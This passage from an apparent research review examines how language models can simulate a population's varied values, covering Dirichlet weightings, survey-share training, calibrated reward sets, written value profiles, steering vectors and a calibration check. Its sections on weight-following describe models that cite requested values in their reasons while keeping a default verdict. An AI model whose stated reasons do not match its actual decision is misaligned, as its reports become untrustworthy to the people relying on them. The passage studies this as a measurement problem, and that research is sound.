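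Problems arise when the population contains many weightings that were rare in training. Lee and colleagues prove that if a change to the model raises its score by Δ under most weightings and lowers it by Δ under the rest, which make up a share ε of the training draws, the average training score changes by (1 − 2ε)Δ. For example, the score might fall only when the humour weight is above 0.8. With parameters of (5, 5), such weights make up 2% of training draws, so the change looks like a gain of 0.96Δ. In a population with parameters (8, 2), which has the same *s* but an average humour weight of 0.8, they make up 56%, and the same change is a loss of 0.13Δ.

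Training on (8, 2) would favour that population, but it could again serve the majority at the expense of a minority, this time the 2% of people who give humour less than half the weight. A compromise would be to draw some practice weightings from the fitted population and the rest from a flat or adversarial Dirichlet. The trade-off matters less for a more capable model, and it would disappear if one model could serve every weighting as well as a specialised model could.

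A mismatch can also distort how much the simulated people disagree. Suppose everyone in a population weights harmlessness and helpfulness nearly equally and would want the hunting list with safety advice. The first failure in Gupta and colleagues' experiments was a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. Such a model might give some of these people the plain list and refuse the others, making them look sharply divided when they agree. The second failure, a model that makes the same trade-off for every weighting, would make a divided population look unanimous.

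Even in a well-trained model, a weight may not have the effect intended by the people who supplied it, because the reward models, like PersonalLLM's, may score on different scales. If humour scores vary twice as widely as helpfulness scores, weights of 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness give humour an effective weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 0.46. The adversary's use of standings does not correct this, because the model still learns from raw rewards. If the developer did not rescale the rewards before training, they could still convert the population's weights afterwards.

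Simulating a population also requires finer control than these studies measured. They mostly averaged scores over many prompts at each weighting, whereas a simulation needs the right spread of answers to one question. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, LambdaMix answers a question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on harmlessness fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, the answer's harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8, although the averages over all prompts followed the weights closely.

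## Matching a population without a Dirichlet

Dynamic Moral Profiling, PersonalLLM and MAESTRO all draw weightings or mixtures from a Dirichlet. Four other studies aim for similar variety without one and differ mainly in the human data they need.

| Method | Human data it needs | Keeps links between values? | Keeps separate camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with one value each | Share of people who favour each value | Only the links the model supplies | At most one camp per value |
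| Training on answer shares | Share of people who give each answer | No | No |
| A small set of reward functions | Several people's votes on each pair of responses | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Written value profiles | Several answers from each person | Yes, if the profiles are accurate | Yes |

### One value per prompt

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, prompted seven open language models with one of Schwartz's ten values at a time. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and adds a short definition. They ran each prompt 100 times on questionnaires about values and behaviour, then mixed the answers into a simulated population.

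The simplest mixture gives each prompt 10% of the population. The alternatives take their proportions from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), which sorted about 92,000 respondents to the European Social Survey into ten value types. Yehudai and colleagues interpret these results as showing that up to 53% of people have no dominant value, and they tried three ways of representing those people. The table shows each option using the survey's figures for Hungary, where 10.4% of people belong to the benevolence type, 0.7% to the power type and 53.0% to none.

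| What to do with the 53% | Benevolence prompt | Power prompt | No value prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and rescale the rest | 22.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Divide them equally among the ten values | 15.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Represent them by the model without a value prompt | 10.4% | 0.7% | 53.0% |

Under the first two options, the population is the limit of a Dirichlet as the total concentration, *s*, approaches zero. Each simulated person has a weight of 1 on one value and 0 on the other nine, so every weight has its largest possible variance and the method of moments gives an *s* of 0.

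The third option adds a large group at a single point. Suppose the unprompted model has the same weighting as the average of the prompted people. The variance of every weight is then 47% of its maximum, and the method of moments gives an *s* of 1/0.47 − 1, or 1.1, for every value. But more than half of this population is near the mean weighting, where a Dirichlet with that *s* places almost nobody. Those members all come from the same prompt, so they differ only by sampling noise.

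The researchers mapped the ten values for each simulated population, placing values that rise together close to each other. They then scored how well each map fitted the human map, with 100 as a perfect fit. The average score across the seven models was 79.4 for equal shares, 80.9 for leaving out the 53%, 81.8 for dividing the 53% equally, and 82.8 for using the unprompted model.

So the human proportions added at most 3.4 points, and most of the structure was there without them. The weightings cannot have produced it either, because with ten equal groups at the corners of the simplex, every pair of weights has the same correlation of −0.11. The circle must come from the model, which rates conformity high and stimulation low when told to value tradition. Part of this is nearly automatic, because the prompts use Schwartz's definitions and the questionnaire covers the same ideas in other words.

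The links between values and behaviour are a harder test. Yehudai and colleagues correlated each value with each behaviour, such as donating to animal welfare, and compared the pattern with published human results. When the unprompted model represented the 53%, the agreement averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.39 for a scale of helping and sharing to 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity. The human figures for that game come from only 46 students. Equal shares averaged slightly higher, at 0.61, so the advantage of the human proportions did not extend to behaviour.

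The main weakness is that none of these scores compares how many people give each answer. A simulated population could have links twice as strong as the human ones and still get a perfect score for behaviour, because correlation does not depend on scale. People who care about only one value might well produce such exaggerated links.

The 53% is also a misreading. Witte and colleagues compared each respondent's values with ten ideal rank orders taken from Schwartz's circle. One order, for example, starts with stimulation, followed by hedonism and self-direction, and ends with conformity, tradition and security. They left respondents unclassified if their values correlated below 0.5 with all ten orders. Someone who cares intensely about both security and stimulation could be unclassified despite having very clear priorities. About 30% of respondents were unclassified overall, from 18.7% in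 Sweden to 54.0% in Israel, and 53.0% is the figure for Hungary in one survey round.

Even respondents who fit a type rank all the values, with one at the top. A Dirichlet with a moderate *s* could represent this ranking better than a corner, which puts all the weight on one value. However, the model would then have to balance several weights at once, which is unnecessary when the prompt contains only one value.

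### Training on the answers themselves

A developer can also leave values out and train the model on how people answered survey questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 questions from OpinionQA. On one question, 54% of Americans called spending on education a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. Training pushes the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards those shares.

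Jo kept 15% of the questions for testing. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's.

| Version of the model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Best single temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen with the human answers known | 0.11 |
| Trained model, on training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained model, on new questions | 0.13 |

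The training therefore carried over well to new questions from the same surveys. On those questions, it did almost as well as the best temperature chosen with the survey results already known. Unlike changing the temperature, training can also change which answer is most likely.

The training carried over to new topics less evenly. Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The distance fell for nearly every pair of topics, but it fell most when the two were related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, were much harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the share of probability that the model misplaced fell only from about 74% to 67%. For a fifth of the new questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any that people gave.

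The training also changed unrelated behaviour. The model trained on opinions became less accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the one trained on *Family Feud* became more accurate. But the *Family Feud* model stopped partway through about a third of its short stories and usually ended its jokes before the punchline. A model this small may be unusually easy to damage, and Jo did not test a larger one.

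Jo's experiments match the American public as a whole and don't test new groups of people. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides some evidence on such groups. It introduced SubPOP, a collection of survey results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, and named a group in each prompt. Training improved predictions even for groups missing from the training data, and the models adapted their answers to the group named. The study leaves open why this works and when it might fail.

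Survey shares are easy to obtain because polling organisations publish them without releasing anyone's individual answers, but they don't show which answers go together. Suppose 40% of an office would cover for Tom and 40% would take a friend's side in a quarrel, and these are the same people. A model that matches both shares but draws each answer separately would produce the following office:

| | Actual staff | Separate draws |
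|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 16% |
| Yes to one | 0% | 48% |
| No to both | 60% | 36% |

The two camps no longer appear, although the answers to each question, taken separately, look exactly right. Naming a group in the prompt helps only if the camps match groups that someone thought to name.

Using one Dirichlet draw per simulated person would link that person's answers across questions, but would probably be less accurate on any single question. The trained model learns the answer shares directly, whereas sampled weightings produce the right shares only if the distribution is right, the values cover what matters and the model applies them as people do.

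### Reward functions that split as people do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do. Each function scores responses and has a share of the total weight. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, functions with about 70% of the weight should score A higher. The set is calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between the share of people and the share of weight favoring A, averaged over pairs of responses, is at most ε.

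The proof that a small set is enough uses random sampling. Suppose we pick *k* people at random and give each person's reward function an equal weight. If a share *p* of the population prefers A, the share among the *k* has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of *k* people must have a mean squared error no larger than the average over all choices, so about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough to keep that error within ε. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, while four are enough for a typical error of 25 points.

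This argument relies on resampling real people, so a set chosen that way would keep many of their links and camps. But nobody can observe a person's complete reward function, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set from the vote shares alone is NP-hard, even for a single prompt. Their practical method trains the functions one at a time. It fits the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, and readjusts all the weights after each addition.

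The method needs several votes on every pair of responses but no record of who cast them, which protects privacy and suits many existing datasets. However, very different populations can produce the same votes. For example, the responses to the hunting question could be a plain list, a list with safety advice and a refusal. If half of a population ranks them in that order and half in the reverse order, the votes on every pair split 50–50. The same happens in a population where all six orders are equally common. Yet the list with safety advice is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. A calibrated set of reward functions could match either population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people to rank more than two responses at a time.

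The researchers also prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often while limiting the damage to calibration. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it could also remove a function that represents a small, coherent minority. The guarantee is also loose. If the average pair splits 75 to 25, the theorem can never guarantee that such outliers hold less than a third of the total weight.

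Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets and compared them with the best possible single function, which always chooses the majority's favourite and so predicts a unanimous vote. Two to four functions were enough to beat it on every dataset, and improvement tapered off at about six.

That comparison is a weak test. Predicting a 50–50 split for every pair would also beat the single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, because the difference between their average squared errors is exactly the average majority minus 0.75. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, two collections of human ratings. On those datasets, two exactly opposite reward functions, weighted equally, would have beaten the single function without learning anything. The average was 76% in PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are reward models, and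 84% in a set of Reddit summaries, so the result is stronger evidence on those two. A single model that predicts the vote share as a probability would have been a stronger baseline.

It is also uncertain whether the functions represent different values. When the researchers used them to select from 100 responses to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five functions all selected cautious, neutral answers that differed mostly in tone and length. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth selected the same response. The study did not train a chatbot on each function, the step that would produce a varied population of answers.

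Choosing one reward function for each answer is the same as drawing from a Dirichlet over the functions with *s* near zero. Raising *s* would produce people who blend the functions, but it would break the calibration. Suppose two functions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and disagree about a pair of responses by equal margins. If each person follows one function, 60% prefer the first response. If each person instead blends the two functions with those weights, 100% prefer it. A developer who wanted such blends would have to fit the functions and *s* together.

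### Describing people in words

The fourth approach keeps track of individuals. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) represents each person with a value profile, a short written description of what they care about. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the profile from some of the person's past ratings. Gemma 2 9B then uses the profile to predict how the person will rate other items. The researchers trained Gemma on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

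They also grouped people by profile. The program takes 100 random profiles, calculates how well each one predicts every person's ratings, and searches for the two, four or eight profiles that predict best when each person is assigned the most suitable one. Those profiles describe the clusters. People need not have rated the same items. The table shows the percentage of ratings predicted correctly in three of the six datasets.

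| What the model knows about the person | Political and social opinions | Offensive comments | Toxic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Most predictive demographic trait | 59.2 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| All demographic traits | 61.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| One of four cluster profiles | 60.1 | 72.6 | 76.4 |
| One of eight cluster profiles | 60.8 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| The person's own profile | 60.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
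| The person's past ratings | 62.3 | 76.3 | 77.0 |

Four clusters predict better than the best single trait in all three datasets. That trait is political ideology in the first, the importance of religion in the second and country in the third. However, the full set of 11 demographic traits predicts opinions slightly better than eight clusters or a person's own profile. Profiles and demographics together reach 62.4%, so each contains information the other lacks.

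In the opinion data, one cluster is mostly liberals and another mostly conservatives, although the program had no access to anyone's politics. In the toxicity data, the clusters differ in how much offensive language people tolerate, and each includes people of different ages, genders, races and countries. Clusters can predict well without being separate camps, as with the three viewpoints that Zheng and colleagues found.

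Clustering worked poorly on other datasets. In ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgments, eight clusters captured 23% of the information in past ratings, compared with 94% for individual profiles. The "people" in that dataset are single values, rights and duties rather than human raters, which probably makes them easy to describe and hard to group. In a small British opinion survey, predictions based on the clusters were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. For these clusters, the paper's appendix lists the same descriptions as for the toxicity data, which are about tolerance of offensive language. That may be a copying mistake, but if the researchers used those descriptions, the poor result is unsurprising.

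Profiles can preserve links between values because each one describes a whole person. One cluster profile for opinions is "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", a combination that a list of average weights would miss. Drawing profiles from those of real people also preserves camps, as resampling survey respondents does. This requires several ratings from each person, linked by a label. The researchers used only people with at least four ratings, and some profiles are based on as few as two ratings.

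Two ratings are consistent with many different sets of values, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Simulated people would then differ in ways that real people do not, which may be why eight shared descriptions predicted better than individual ones in two columns of the table. A Dirichlet handles sparse evidence better because it keeps someone with two citations close to the population's average.

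The main weakness for simulating a population is that the study tested this use only briefly. The researchers sampled 100 profiles for each item to estimate how often two people would agree about it. In all three datasets with suitable data, the estimates explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement. Measured agreement is noisy because only about five people rated each item, so the simulation may be more accurate than it appears.

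A Dirichlet would also let a researcher make the population more or less divided by changing *s*. Written descriptions have no equivalent parameter, and they don't give the size of each weight. A profile might state that Ana puts honesty before loyalty, but she refuses to lie for Tom at an honesty weight of 0.6 and would agree at 0.35, even if honesty were still her largest weight. Without a number, a researcher cannot calculate which answer Ana's profile should produce, and so cannot check whether the model gives it.

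## Whether models follow the weights they are given

A model given a simulated person's numerical weight for each value may not give the answer those weights imply. Sampled weightings represent a population only if each value influences the model's decision in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a model acts only on the largest weight. This time Tom wants a smaller favour. He asks a colleague to tell the manager, falsely, that he phoned ahead. The lie scores −0.4 on honesty, +0.6 on loyalty and +0.5 on care. One colleague gives honesty a weight of 0.51, another gives it 0.90, and both split the rest equally between loyalty and care. Their weighted sums are +0.07 and about −0.3, so the first colleague should agree and the second should refuse. The model refuses for both because honesty has the largest weight in both cases.

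The table shows the share of colleagues who agree when their weightings come from the office's Dirichlet, with parameters (5, 3, 2).

| | Weights count in proportion | Largest weight decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's original request | 29% | 28% |
| The smaller lie | 70% | 28% |

The Dirichlet fits the office perfectly in both columns, but the model's answers about the smaller lie are badly wrong. A researcher who checked only the original request would see an almost exact match. The error grows when the colleagues' weightings are more alike. With the same mean weighting and a total concentration, *s*, of 100, about 95% of colleagues would agree to the smaller lie, but the model would agree about 1% of the time.

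### Telling the failures apart

A model can exaggerate the weights, treating differences between them as more important than they should be. In the extreme case, it acts on the largest weight alone. A model can also ignore the weights, or cite the requested values in its reasons but give the same verdict it would have given without them. A model given one of Dynamic Moral Profiling's profiles might do the latter.

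To tell these apart, a researcher can raise honesty's weight from 0 to 1, divide the rest between loyalty and care in a ratio of 3 to 2, and note the weight at which the model starts to refuse.

| Model's behaviour | Original request | Smaller lie | Values in its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights in proportion | Refuses above 0.41 | Refuses above 0.58 | Change with the weights |
| Acts on the largest weight | Refuses above 0.38 | Refuses above 0.38 | Change with the weights |
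| Ignores the weights | Same verdict throughout | Same verdict throughout | Stay the same |
| Cites the values but keeps its verdict | Same verdict throughout | Same verdict throughout | Change with the weights |

Researchers can't detect exaggeration from one dilemma, because even a perfectly proportional model switches abruptly from agreeing to refusing as the weights change. However, a proportional model's switching point should vary between dilemmas. A model may also cite the values without applying them in its verdict. Counting the values it mentions would miss this, so researchers need to record verdicts and reasons separately.

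Asking a model what it values is a poor substitute for observing its decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a study of ten frontier models, found only limited agreement between the values measured with a questionnaire and those the models acted on in scenarios.

Correlation, a common measure of control, can also mislead. If a model's score on some value jumps from its minimum to its maximum halfway through an even sweep of weights, the correlation between score and weight is still 0.87. If the score rises linearly but covers only a tenth of the range it should, the correlation is 1.

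### Weights written into the prompt

The broadest test of graded values describes the grades in words instead of numbers. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They tested 32 values, duties and rights on 500 questions. To measure how strongly an answer expressed a value, they had Gemma 3 27B rank it among texts of known intensity, which gave a score from −10 to 10. They then subtracted the score of the model's ordinary answer.

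Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted the most. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 hardly moved on values such as benevolence, even when instructed to reject them strongly. The size of the shift also depended on the value. Conformity barely moved in either direction, hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, and security had little room to rise because the models already expressed it strongly.

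Models' resistance to rejecting a value matters less for sampled weightings, because these are never negative. A weight of zero means the model should be indifferent to the value, not hostile to it. The models' weak response to the weight on conformity is a more serious problem. If people differ mainly in how much they value conformity, their simulated counterparts may all give much the same answers.

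Kim and colleagues also set several values at once, which is closer to giving a model a weighting. For two similar values, the answers roughly followed the requested ratio. For opposed values, models tended to favour one and downplay the other. With five values, they set one to "strongly values", two to "slightly values", one to "slightly rejects" and one to "strongly rejects". The strongly valued one dominated, and the rejected ones mostly faded towards neutral. A slightly valued one could even fall, as conformity did when universalism was dominant.

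This resembles exaggeration, but "strongly" and "slightly" have no fixed ratio, so the result doesn't show how far the models departed from proportion. The scores also measure the values expressed in an answer, which may not match the choice made in it. In one example, the models had to answer as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, and choose between a charity and a personal luxury. Seven of the ten kept the luxury. Claude declined the role, Phi-4 suggested dividing the money, and Qwen3 donated it, explaining that its values required it to act against its loved ones' interests. Qwen3 seems to have used the requested value to justify its default choice.

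The effect of an instruction also fades. Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 a setting for benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation, and the answers drifted towards neutral. A simulation that asks one person many questions should therefore repeat the weighting with each question.

Models follow the value profiles of real people only modestly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tested the profiles of 152 survey respondents on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and found short profiles more effective than full ones. The rank correlation rose from 0.13 with no profile in the prompt to 0.37 with a few relevant values. With those few values in the prompt, human readers rated the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. The match was worst for people who put values such as power and achievement first, so a simulated population could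 lean towards care and tolerance even if the sampled weightings were exactly right.

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tested whether models follow numerical scores, though for personality traits rather than values. They wrote five trait scores from 0 to 100 into the prompt, varied one while holding the others at 50, and gave the model a personality questionnaire. The measured scores moved in the requested direction, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.94 across three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and two question formats. But they often moved by the wrong amount. On random profiles, the typical error was 18 to 25 points, compared with about 29 for a model that scored 50 every time.

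When Cho and colleagues trained a small network to convert the five numbers into a learned prompt, the error fell to between 9 and 12 points. So even small models can express fine gradations, and much of the difficulty is getting them to act on numbers written as text. Training a model on sampled weights, as MAESTRO does, is another way to address this difficulty.

### Leaving the arithmetic to software

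A model may not need to apply the weights itself if a formula can do it. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing the response closest to a target profile, such as high care and low authority. In one, the model read the target and chose a response. In the other, the model scored every response on each attribute, guided by five similar examples, and a formula selected the response whose scores were closest to the target.

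They tested both on 336 moral questions, using six moral foundations, and on 500 ordinary requests, using five qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over a sample of targets. Choosing at random would be right about half the time.

| Task and model | Model chooses | Formula chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
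| Moral questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary requests, Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

On moral questions, the larger model was no better than the smaller one at following a target in its prompt. Prompting also worked less well as the number of attributes grew, and it worked poorly when the target called for low scores on every attribute. The formula worked about equally well for high and low targets, but it still produced many errors.

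These targets set levels: a target of 0.5 for care means the response should be neutral on care, whereas a weight of 0.5 would make care half of the decision. Adams and colleagues leave weighted targets to future work, but the change would be simple. The model would score Tom's lie once on honesty, loyalty and care, and software would calculate the weighted sum for each of a thousand sampled colleagues.

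The response to the weights would then be proportional by construction, and any remaining error would come from the scores and affect every simulated person. If the model scored Tom's original lie at −0.4 on honesty instead of −0.8, the share who agree would rise from 29% to 70%. This approach also needs a list of possible answers, and the model would still have to write reasons to match the chosen answer.

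### Inferring weights from decisions

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the most relevant test for simulated people. The researchers wrote persona descriptions for 24 profiles with different weights on their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The personas then played three games in which those aims conflicted, such as sharing a limited resource, and the researchers estimated the preferences that best explained each persona's choices.

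The model of the choices also allows for short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses, because a persona that cared about the environment but planned badly could otherwise look selfish. The estimated preferences broadly matched the intended priorities, but the match varied by aim, language model and game. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, so a persona whose test answers match its intended weights may still act on different ones.

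As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a step-by-step test of numeric value weights on the strongest current models. Those models may follow weights much better than the small or older ones in most of these studies, so a researcher who plans to use one of them would have to test it.

### Weights added to activations

A steering vector bypasses the prompt. To build one for honesty, a researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they express honesty, runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The average difference within the pairs is the vector, *v*. While the model writes an answer, software changes each activation *h* to

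h + λ*v*,

where λ is the strength. To apply a whole weighting, it seems natural to add one vector per value, with strengths in proportion to the weights.

This works as intended only if the vectors are at right angles to each other. Suppose the vectors for security and conformity each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. With strengths of 0.6 for security and 0.2 for conformity, the total shift is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7 along security and 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 along conformity, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 instead of the intended 3 to 1. If security and self-direction have a cosine of −0.5, strengths of 0.6 for security and 0.2 for self-direction give shifts of 0.5 and −0.1, so the model moves away from self-direction even though that value has a positive weight.

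A researcher could solve for strengths that cancel the overlap between vectors, but that assumes the answers change linearly with the activations. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards organisations' values, lists several methods meant to reduce interference or loss of fluency when vectors are added. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which adding vectors worked when they were nearly at right angles, and another in which the vectors for personality traits were not independent. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one framework's vector can be substituted for another's.

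Even a single steering vector needs calibration. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that three personality traits changed steadily as the vector's strength rose, excluding settings that made the text much less fluent. But when Cho and colleagues set strengths from trait scores, the typical error was 27 to 29 points, about the same as scoring 50 every time. Human readers rated the resulting conversations 20 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74 for prompting. Kim and colleagues found that steering vectors had a limited effect on values in Qwen3-32B.

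Vectors may be more useful alongside a prompt. In the study of 152 profiles, adding vectors for up to two values to the prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.48. With more than two, the vectors tended to dilute one another's effects.

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steer a small model, usually Llama 3 8B, towards one value at a time. They don't add vectors together because they consider combined steering unstable. Their system picks the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31, then steers the model towards each in a separate run, using a classifier to set the strength. It combines the answer distributions from the six runs to match a population.

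With Llama 2 13B as the main model, VISPA's answers to general opinion and moral questions were closer to people's answers than those from prompts that assign personas, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.25 compared with 0.38. On health questions, choosing relevant values instead of six random ones lowered the range of distances across six main models from 0.21–0.31 to 0.18–0.26. But when asked to reflect a particular value on the general questions, VISPA was correct 37.3% of the time, slightly below the 37.7% for personas.

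The main experiments do not test graded weights, and combining separate runs would not easily add them. If software took answers from each value's run in proportion to that value's sampled weight, each answer would still follow a single value, as in a population with *s* near zero. Ana would cover for Tom in 40% of answers, and half of the office's answers would favour the lie, whatever the real value of *s*.

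### A calibration check

A researcher can measure how a model responds to weights before using it to simulate anyone:

1. Collect several dozen dilemmas in which the values conflict to different degrees, and have people score each action on each value.
2. Raise one weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, keeping the ratios among the other weights fixed.
3. Ask about every dilemma several times at each step, recording the verdict and the values in the reasons.
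4. At each step, estimate the weights that best explain the verdicts, and plot them against the weights in the prompt.

For the last step, a simple model of the verdicts is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − β(v_1 x_1 + … + v_K x_K))),

where x_k is the action's score on value k and v_k is the effective weight, the weight the model appears to use. The effective weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The constant *b* allows for a general leaning towards agreement, and β is higher when the model applies its weights more consistently. The researcher estimates *b* and β once for the whole sweep, and the effective weights separately at each step.

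If the model responds in proportion to the stated weights, the points lie on a diagonal line. A flat line means the weight doesn't affect its verdicts, and the record of its reasons shows whether it still mentions the value. If the model exaggerates the differences between weights, the curve is S-shaped, as in this invented example with two values, where the effective weights are proportional to the squares of the stated ones.

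| Stated weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weight | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researcher can use the curve in reverse to correct each sampled weighting. For an effective weight of 0.6, the prompt should state 0.55. With more values, the researcher takes the square root of each sampled weight and rescales the results to sum to 1, so Ana's (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.46, 0.27, 0.27) in the prompt. *Persona Dosing* (2026) applies the same idea to activations, using a measured response curve to convert a requested trait score into a steering strength.

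Raising *s* would not adequately correct for this exaggeration, because it reduces only the spread between people, and exaggeration also shifts the average. For example, squaring the office's mean weighting of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and renormalizing gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). The correction therefore has to apply to each draw.

Each value needs its own sweep, because models respond to some values more than others. The researcher should then test the corrected prompts on new dilemmas and on weightings that change several values at once, since a curve for one value may not show interference between values. Where the curve is flat, changing the stated weight does not change the verdicts, so no correction is possible.

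The diagonal is also the right target only if people decide by weighted sums. Some may follow whichever value matters most to them, and a model that exaggerates differences in weight would then represent them better than a proportional one. Asking the survey respondents about the same dilemmas would show which curve the model should match.
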